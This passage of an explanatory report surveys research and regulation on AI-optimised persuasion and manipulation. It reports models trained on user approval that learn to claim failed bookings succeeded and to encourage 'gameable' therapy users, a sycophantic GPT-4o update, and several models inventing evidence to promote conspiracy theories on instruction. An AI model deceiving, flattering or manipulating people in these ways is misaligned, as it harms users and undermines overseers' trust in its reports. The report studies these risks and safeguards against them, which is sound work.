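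The researchers also gave models from five companies the opening questions of 883 real political conversations. Other models judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral. Between 64% and 80% of the answers were neutral, and every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones. Grok had the smallest liberal lead (7 points) but also the largest share of conservative answers (13%), so its apparent balance came partly from taking strong positions on both sides. The judges often disagreed, and two came from companies whose models they were judging, so small differences between models don't mean much.

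Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,523 Americans to test whether such leanings influence people. Each participant considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before giving an opinion on a proposal, most discussed it for three minutes with a model that leaned left or right on that topic. Some of the models had hidden instructions to argue for their side, while others had no such instructions.

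The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points). Converting the study's odds ratios into points gives a range of roughly −1.7 to 1.4, so a small effect is possible. Hidden instructions to argue a side added 10.6 points. The study's headline result, that talking to a model moves people 3.5 points towards its position, is an average of these two conditions.

The instructions worked in both directions, and the effect was somewhat larger for conservative arguments than for liberal ones. A left-leaning set of models therefore doesn't necessarily argue badly for conservative positions. The comparison is rough, though, because different models argued for each side.

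A supplier's decision to steer a model seems to influence the public much more than the model's default leaning does. The experiment also supports the earlier finding that hidden steering can work when the conversation is already about the issue. Such conversations aren't limited to elections. The Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite also found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 11 times the share that concerned elections or voting. But people who raise these subjects themselves may be harder to persuade than participants discussing an assigned proposal, so the effect per conversation could be much smaller than 10 points.

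Governments can also try to influence a model's answers without owning the model, by publishing text that it learns from or finds in searches. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media to study this. In its case study, Russia's English-language state media covered international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrated on Ukraine. A model that relies on English-language news could therefore draw on the Russian government's view of many more subjects than the Ukrainian government's.

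### What limits a supplier

Users can leave a supplier they distrust. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If people chose their everyday assistants this way, a partisan supplier would mostly reach users who share its politics. But more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot, and people can only choose this way if they know which way a bot leans.

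Suspicion of bias also makes a model less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economic policies on which they disagreed with most economists. Those who first read a warning that the chatbot might be biased were persuaded less. One version of the warning included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party the participant opposed. A supplier whose model has a partisan reputation, as Grok now does, may therefore have less influence over political opponents than a supplier that people consider neutral.

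Users also notice when a chatbot pushes harder, and they may like its replies less. In the UBI study, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher than an ordinary chat on how much it tried to persuade them. The researchers also used a reward model, trained to predict which replies users like, to score stealthy and openly persuasive replies to the same messages. The stealthy replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

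A supplier can avoid some of this by telling each user what they want to hear. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the political views it inferred from a user's instructions and memory, even on unrelated topics. Doing this may keep customers, but the supplier gives up the chance to move them all in one direction.

These limits are weaker for a supplier with few competitors. Aldahoul and colleagues expect many users to pick the cheapest model regardless of its politics, which would let wealthy people fund models as political investments, as some already do with newspapers. Their experiment didn't test how people choose a model.

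### The case that access spreads influence

Cheap persuasion could also help those who have little influence now. The professional canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, and their conversations typically lasted ten minutes, so each cost about £23, more than most small charities can pay. A chatbot raised more money per conversation and costs very little to run. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

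Open models are close enough to the leading ones that software is unlikely to be a small group's main disadvantage. Someone with the best model might be 1.5 times as persuasive, which matters in a close contest but is small compared with differences in audience size.

A charity that can now write as well as a large company still has to find readers. If everybody's messages improve by the same percentage, a sender with 20 times the audience still has 20 times the effect, and the absolute gap grows. Cheaply produced messages could also crowd inboxes and feeds, making paid placement and existing audiences more valuable. Platforms may respond with stricter identity checks, which would keep out some fake accounts but give the platforms more control over who can reach the public.

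Outspending opponents on AI hasn't guaranteed success either. The side that paid for most of the AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms lost heavily, though the advertisements may still have won some votes.

Competing messages can offset each other, as in the second row of the contest table. This happens most in elections, where both main parties have money and argue against each other about equally often. It happens less with a technical regulation that would cost one industry a lot and each member of the public a little, because the industry has a reason to pay for persuasion and may face no organised opponent.

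### AI developers and their own interests

Rules on AI could be a case of this kind, with the added problem that the companies with a stake in the rules also supply the AI that does the persuading. Velez and colleagues chose UBI for their experiment partly because AI developers have an interest in it. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by Altman, has studied UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Velez and colleagues think companies are more likely to steer users towards policies like UBI than to take sides on abortion, where they have no obvious stake.

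Their results suggest that such steering would achieve little if it had to stay hidden. Among people who had opposed UBI, eight weeks of arguments made in passing in its favour moved attitudes by 0.057 standard deviations. The experiment isn't evidence that any developer has tried this, and it didn't test arguments about AI regulation. A developer's own products might have more chances to make those arguments, because people often ask chatbots about AI.

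A law may depend on a few dozen officials, so a developer could affect it without reaching many people. If those officials used the developer's assistant to summarise evidence or compare drafts of a bill, the conversation would already be about the policy, as it was in Aldahoul's experiment, where hidden instructions shifted opinions. But officials also hear from advisers, rival companies and campaigners, and they know more about the issue than most survey participants, so an experiment on ordinary voters can't show how much an assistant would sway officials.

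## When optimising for a metric produces manipulation

An assistant could persuade an official with an accurate summary of the evidence or with an invented statistic. If its developer measures only the official's final decision, both count as equally successful. The invented statistic is plainly manipulative, but many cases are less clear, and philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins.

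### Four definitions and three letters

Suppose a charity built 40 wells last year and 10 have already broken down. An accurate letter gives both figures, a selective letter mentions only the 40 new wells, and a false letter says all 40 are working. The table applies four definitions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

| Manipulation means | Accurate letter | Selective letter | False letter |
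|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking someone into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention | No | Yes, if the charity wants readers to assume the wells work | Yes |
| Influencing people in a way they don't notice and couldn't easily notice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing their reasoning altogether | No | No | No |
| Playing on a weakness | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |

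Defining manipulation strictly as "bypassing reason" excludes even lies, because someone who believes a lie can reason perfectly well from it. A looser definition, which counts every influence other than rational argument, is too broad because it would make graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview manipulative.

The definitions based on trickery and hidden influence handle the letters better, but they miss nagging and peer pressure, which people usually notice and which needn't involve a trick. The weakness definition covers these. It would also apply if the charity sent the accurate letter, with a photograph of a dying child, to a supporter whose own child had just died, because the charity would be exploiting grief. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined two of these ideas, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness.

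Work on AI uses similar definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If the selective letter persuades someone to pay for a well they would gladly have funded after reading the accurate letter, only the process is harmful.

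### Manipulation that nobody intended

Many definitions of manipulation assume that the manipulator has a mind. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. This definition doesn't cover a bandit algorithm choosing between letters, because the algorithm has no beliefs about such norms.

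*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking at a system's incentives, intent and covertness, and the harm it causes. In the version of intent that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes, a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require human-like thought, and it separates a systematic pattern of manipulation from an accident.

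A definition by the philosopher Michael Klenk fits optimisers better. He says a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the manipulator wants. An algorithm that selects letters only by how much they raise in donations meets this definition even when it selects the accurate letter. That seems too broad, but the definition identifies the risk correctly, because the algorithm would have selected the false letter if that letter had raised more.

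Suppose the accurate letter raises the giving rate by 3 percentage points, the selective letter by 3.6 and the false letter by 4. A bandit algorithm will settle on the false letter, just as it would settle on a better photograph. No one has to intend to deceive. A language model asked for 500 drafts may leave the broken wells out of some to save space and get facts wrong in others, and the charity's staff may notice only that donations went up. Readers are unlikely to warn them, since people mostly fail to notice inaccurate claims.

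In simulations, optimisers do behave this way. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences and measured what else changed:

| Setting | Gain in the target metric | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

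Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a real market.

Manipulation also doesn't always work better than honest argument. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with it. The researchers instructed one version to use manipulative tactics. They gave another a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally. On investments and supplements, the first version had more effect on some measures of belief.

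Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour, while maligning other people correlated with larger changes in belief. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. If they are causal, an optimiser trained on real responses would learn to stop appealing to guilt and start maligning people.

### Models told to promote conspiracy theories

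The charity example depends on the assumption that a false letter can be more persuasive than an accurate one. If people could tell good evidence from bad, optimising for persuasion would favour the truth by itself. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. In Experiment 3, they instead told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

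| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4. Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
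| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

(The numbers in the first column are those of the experiments.)

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The experiments lacked a control group that received no persuasion, but earlier studies with the same method found almost no change in such groups.

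Unlike the other three models in the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but other leading companies had not done so as of early 2026.

Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the effect of promoting conspiracies by about 7 points without clearly weakening the arguments against them. Roughly 3 of those 7 points came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. In the remaining conversations, the effect of promotion was 64% of its original size. The comparison uses separately recruited samples, and the researchers didn't preregister the third experiment. But the difference is large, and within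 that experiment the researchers randomly assigned which side the model argued.

Promotion still worked to some extent because a model can mislead people with true statements, a practice researchers call paltering. In the first three experiments, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A rule against false claims would block the charity's false letter but might not block the selective one.

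Corrections worked well. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants learned that it might have lied, and a new copy of the model went through the false claims with them. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. One participant initially gave a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o invented evidence for it, and fell to 10% after the correction. However, the correcting model had access to the whole conversation and the persuader's secret instructions, and it replied within minutes. People misled outside an experiment rarely get such a quick and well-informed correction.

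Other results also suggested that the truth has some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, participants also drafted social media posts. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would publicly post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when it was supposed to argue for it, and the share fell by 21 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody published these posts.

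It's less clear which kind of AI people prefer. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments of the model promoting the theory as stronger and more informative. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, they gave higher ratings to the model arguing against the theory.

### Learning from users' approval

Costello and colleagues told their models to mislead people, but models can also learn to do so from feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen by training small models on approval from simulated users.

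In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. The model started out behaving well but learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

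Most real users wouldn't reward that, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable". The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A system optimised for approval can raise its score by tailoring its advice to each type of user. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Honest advice wins approval from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of gameable ones, while encouragement wins approval from 50% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. Giving everyone honest advice earns 79.2% approval overall. Encouraging only the gameable users raises this to 80.2%. The gain is small, but the metric doesn't penalise how it was achieved. An inspector who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two bad ones.

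The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. When another AI filtered lies about bookings out of the training data, the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to find such people if they exist, but not how common they are.

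A real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. In a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. The update changed several things at once, including memory, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

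Real users sometimes approve of replies that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. In over 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

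Users' regret seems to depend on whether they realise that something went wrong. Conversations in which users had apparently sent a message written by Claude, or otherwise acted against their own values, got worse ratings than average, often because the users said they regretted it. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs got better ratings than average.

Companies can reduce the problem by not training on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they chose the reply it scored highest out of up to 32, harmful deference stayed about as common. Such a model wouldn't push an assistant towards manipulation as raw approval might, but it wouldn't remove existing manipulation.

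### Changing what people want

So far, the optimiser has taken people's wants as given and misled them about how to satisfy them. A system that deals with the same person for months has another option, which is to change what the person wants. Its total reward over T days is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$$

where a is what the system shows the person, θ is the person's tastes, and u is the resulting reward, such as clicks. The second equation means that today's choice affects tomorrow's tastes. A system that plans ahead can therefore show something for its effect on θ, even if it earns less today.

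Suppose an app recommends one video a day to somebody who likes nature videos and clicks on half of them. Over 100 days, that gives 50 clicks. If the app shows angry political videos instead, the person clicks on only 30% for the first 20 days, but then develops a taste for them and clicks on 70%. That gives 6 + 56 = 62 clicks. An app that maximises the chance of the next click would therefore keep showing nature videos, while one that maximises clicks over all 100 days would show the political ones.

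The app could satisfy this person's preferences better than before because it has changed them, so satisfying preferences is an unsafe standard for a system that can also shape them. Judging the app by the person's original preferences doesn't work either, because learning to enjoy opera or no longer wanting cigarettes would count as a failure. A better test might be whether the person would have agreed to the change on the first day, knowing how the app would bring it about. But this is hard to measure, and people may not know in advance what they would come to value.

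*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives a related example, in which a recommender gains by making its users more predictable. It adds that the incentive to change users tends to be stronger when a system can influence them easily.

For language models, the claim that planning further ahead leads to more manipulation is still mostly theoretical. When Williams and colleagues trained models to plan up to ten steps ahead, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with planning one or two steps ahead. They expect better training methods to make the problem worse. An app can also change its users' tastes without planning ahead, if its designers run long A/B tests and keep whichever version has the most active users after six months.

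### Vulnerable users and companions

People who are already struggling may lose the most from this kind of manipulation. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse, isolation or suicidal thoughts, in about one in 300. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, those rates would mean about 330,000 conversations a week with signs of severe vulnerability and up to 100,000 with severe potential for distortion.

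In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or wrote all their romantic messages, which they sent unchanged. Potential harm was mostly more common when users were vulnerable, dependent or emotionally attached. Some users treated Claude as a partner, with anniversaries and a shared history, and became distressed about message limits. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe dependence seemed to have no working support from other people.

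These figures come from automated classifiers that assessed one conversation at a time, so they can't show what happened to the users afterwards. They also don't show that Claude caused the vulnerability, since people in a crisis may turn to Claude. The rates rose during 2025 in conversations that users rated, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

A companion app that trains on time spent or subscriptions renewed would have a stronger incentive to deepen attachment than a general-purpose assistant like Claude. The metric would fall if a lonely user made friends and left, and it could rise if a reply made the user feel guilty about saying goodnight and kept them talking for another ten minutes. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) counts chatbot output that steers users towards prolonged or repeated interaction as a "dark pattern", a term for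 a design that works against the user.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Age, religion and politics made no reliable difference, so a company that protects only an obvious group, such as the elderly, could easily miss the people most at risk of being misled.

### Is all persuasion selective?

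One reply to these worries is that every message leaves things out. A doctor has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a charity can't describe every well in one letter. If senders have to select, it may seem unfair to object when they select what works.

A charity's fundraising letter has to leave something out, but that doesn't justify hiding the fact that a quarter of its wells have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded train to make this kind of point. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival misses an interview. A fair test for the letter is whether the missing fact would change many readers' decisions, as the failed wells might but the colour of the pumps wouldn't. Optimising for donations makes the problem worse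 because the omissions that raise donations most are often the ones that matter most to readers.

Optimised persuasion can leave people better informed. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) challenged the common view that facts can't move people who want to believe in a conspiracy. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to theories that are still developing. GPT-4o argued against conspiracies about as well when it had to be accurate, so honesty seems to make persuasion only slightly less effective in these cases, if at all.

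Optimised messages can also help people do what they already want to do. The reminders about financial aid in New York helped students who meant to apply, and a message that gets a smoker through a craving supports the smoker's own plan to quit. Simon lists help with quitting smoking as a good use of persuasive AI.

A good goal doesn't settle which methods are acceptable. A stop-smoking app optimised for days without cigarettes will favour a false story about instant lung damage whenever that story works. Many philosophers would say this lie is wrong to some degree even if it benefits the smoker, because an honest method would have been better. But smokers can choose some of the methods as well as the goal. Someone who signs up to see frightening photographs at moments of temptation knows what the app is doing and can switch it off.

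## Laws, company policies and technical safeguards

Safeguards can apply to every step of persuasion optimisation: the data a sender uses, the model that writes the message, the message itself, its delivery, and the measurement of its effects. They are especially hard to apply when a sender runs an open model on its own computers, when the model's supplier is doing the persuading, or when the message is accurate but one-sided.

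| Safeguard | Sender with an open model | Supplier itself | Accurate but one-sided message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rules for political targeting (data) | Work if regulators can find the sender | Work | Limit only who gets it |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques (model and message) | Works if regulators can find the sender | Works | Works only if significant harm is likely |
| Usage policies and refusals (model) | Fail | Fail | Mostly fail |
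| Accuracy instructions (message) | Fail | Fail | Mostly fail |
| AI labels (message) | Need an honest sender | Need an honest supplier | Have little effect |
| Limits on length and speed (delivery) | Fail | Fail | Work |
| Persuasion tests and audits (measurement) | Work only before release | Work with enough access | Work |

### Data: limits on profiling

The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It lets online campaigns use personal data to decide who sees a political advertisement only on three conditions:

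- whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned
- that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- nobody profiles people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health

People who refuse must still be able to use the service without political advertisements. A party may email its own members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, but only if it doesn't use personal data to select among them. A party that scored its members with an uplift model and sent each the most promising appeal would lose this exemption.

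Pulse Z reports that it has become nearly impossible to build a legal database of potential voters. But the rules mainly restrict tailoring, which usually makes messages only slightly more persuasive. A campaign can still test 100 messages on paid participants and send everyone the most persuasive one. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that adapts to what a voter types counts as "targeting".

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using sensitive data to target advertisements, and from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Personality isn't on the list of sensitive data, so a retailer could probably still aim one advertisement at introverts and another at extraverts if it had a legal basis for using the data. American federal law sets no comparable limit on campaigns, which can build uplift models from public voting records.

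### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and harmful manipulation comes first in the list of nine on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
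3. These techniques materially distort behaviour. They make people appreciably less able to take an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on manipulative systems applies even if nobody intends the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because its training rewards it. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

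Suppose an AI system optimises an online donation advertisement for the charity with the broken wells, and selects a version claiming that all 40 wells work. This is a deceptive technique, and it probably distorts behaviour, since some donors would not have given if they had known that ten wells were broken. But a £20 loss is hardly significant harm to a donor.

Sending the advertisement to more people doesn't clearly change this. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant. The ban may therefore not apply even if a million donors lose £20 each. Persuasion optimisation typically has small effects on many people, so most of it falls outside the ban. The result would be different if the same system sold ruinous loans to people in poor neighbourhoods, which the Commission uses as an example of exploitation.

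A deceptive political advertisement is also hard to fit into the main harms the Commission lists, which are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A changed vote is none of these, although wider harm to society can add to them.

Leaving out the broken wells could count as deception too. The Commission uses EU consumer law as a guide to what distorts a decision, and under that law even accurate information can mislead if it is presented badly enough. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so a shop's misleading advertisement can be illegal even when the AI Act doesn't apply.

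A developer might train a companion chatbot to maximise subscription renewals, and the chatbot might learn to make lonely users feel guilty when they try to leave. Exploiting users' emotional dependence is a manipulative technique, and it distorts their behaviour if it makes them keep paying.

The Commission considers that the ban does not apply to a companion whose human-like manner only makes it more engaging, but does apply if the companion is likely to cause serious psychological harm, such as addiction-like use that leads to suicidal behaviour. A developer that could have foreseen such harm and took no precautions can't defend itself by saying it meant no harm. To apply the ban, however, a regulator would need to know what happened to users after their conversations, and the developer holds most of that information.

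The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that none had announced any action by early 2026. It describes enforcement as highly fragmented, with Ireland, for instance, planning to divide the work among its central bank, its media regulator and other bodies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but that investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other firms.

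The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The courts could therefore set the threshold for harm lower or higher. The ban covers open-source systems, but an authority would have to find out who was running one before it could enforce the ban.

### Company policies and refusals

An AI company's safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what the company does if it finds them. Its usage policy lists what customers may not do.

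| Company | Persuasion in the safety framework | Political use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked from 2023, dropped in April 2025 | October 2025 policy bans campaigning and lobbying |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for harmful manipulation added in September 2025 | Google bans misleading claims about democratic processes, but not campaigning as such |
| Anthropic | No persuasion threshold in the 2025 versions | Since September 2025, bans deceptive political content and voter targeting, but no longer all campaign material |

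OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Both companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI must therefore still assess harmful manipulation, even though its own framework no longer covers persuasion.

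These policies change often, and a company can relax its own rules whenever it likes, so they offer no protection against the supplier. Companies also pass some of the responsibility to their customers. In *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI tells customers in the EU that it expects them to avoid banned uses. Under the Commission's guidelines, suppliers should also build in safeguards against misuse they can foresee, because a contract term alone isn't enough.

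Models don't reliably refuse requests that their developers' policies forbid. When Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 88%, 94% and 97% respectively, although Google and Anthropic both forbid deceptive uses.

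Anyone who controls a model's further training can also remove its refusals. Costello's and Dalmiere's teams both used models that had lost their refusals this way, and a sender with an open model can do the same without permission.

### Message: deception, accuracy and labels

In the United States, the main federal safeguard is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which long predates AI and bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and leaving out an important fact can be enough. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

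The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this law, accepts that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, so the old American rule fits optimised advertising better than the EU's new one. The American rule also covers the design of a sales process. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

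But Section 5 applies to commerce, so it doesn't cover a political campaign's arguments. It also mostly excludes genuine non-profits, so the charity with the broken wells would be more likely to face a lawsuit from its state's attorney general than from the FTC. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court confirmed that states can sue fundraisers who deceive donors about where their money goes.

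Since 2019, California has banned the use of undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. The law was written for websites and apps, so it may not cover text messages. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. A California law on companion chatbots, with special protections for minors, took effect in January 2026. In 2024, federal regulators decided that AI voices count as artificial voices under the robocall rules, so callers generally need prior consent to use them.

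Accuracy rules can apply to the model as well as the sender. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to argue accurately made it worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But the instruction works only if whoever controls the model wants it to, and a model that obeys can still mislead by choosing which facts to include. A better check would look for important omissions, but this is much harder to automate than checking one sentence at a time.

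Labels telling people they are dealing with AI are easier to require. The AI Act has made them compulsory since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026).

Disclosing that a message comes from an AI does little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages that moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. Telling people that an AI had written the message made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved, although nearly everyone believed the label. Participants in the election experiments also knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them, and many still changed their minds.

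People found ChatGPT less persuasive after DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them that it might be biased against their party. A label that discloses a motive, such as "this assistant is paid to recommend our products", might therefore help more than "this is an AI". But even a specific warning can fail. Carrella and colleagues used pop-ups to warn people about microtargeting, and the microtargeted messages were still more persuasive.

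### Delivery: political advertising after the platforms left

The EU's political advertising regulation also requires labels showing who paid for an advertisement, what it cost and whether the sender targeted it (European Commission). Targeted online advertisements must give further details, including the groups the sender chose, the kinds of data it used and any use of AI to pick the audience. In the month before an election, publishers have 48 hours to deal with complaints. The fine for breaking the labelling rules can reach 6% of annual turnover.

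Google and Meta responded by leaving the EU market for political advertisements, and by October 2025 neither company officially accepted them. Both blamed operational difficulties and legal uncertainty, according to PPC Land. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* explains that Meta objected mainly to the rules on targeting.

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was one of the first tests of these bans. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that the number of political advertisements fell, but many still appeared. Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) describes three Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle or local news outlets and promoted videos of the justice minister. The pages ran 1,257 paid advertisements, of which Meta classified 45 as political.

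Another page ran only AI-generated videos about the threat of war. It had a few hundred followers, but several of its videos reached hundreds of thousands of people through paid promotion. By the end, it was targeting only five municipalities in the minister's constituency. Meta removed 15 of the page's 129 advertisements, reportedly because of violent images. None of the advertisements disclosed the use of AI.

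The bans also made political advertising harder to monitor. Google closed its archive of political advertisements and deletes the ones it takes down, so researchers have to find them while they are running. Influencers who promote a party in ordinary posts don't appear in any archive, even if somebody rewards them for it.

By January 2026, Hungary had not named an authority to enforce the labelling rules or set any penalties. The enforcement gap is smaller for the targeting rules, because the regulation assigns them to existing data protection authorities. The governing party, Fidesz, lost the election after 16 years in power (UTS (2026)), but its advertisements may still have had an effect.

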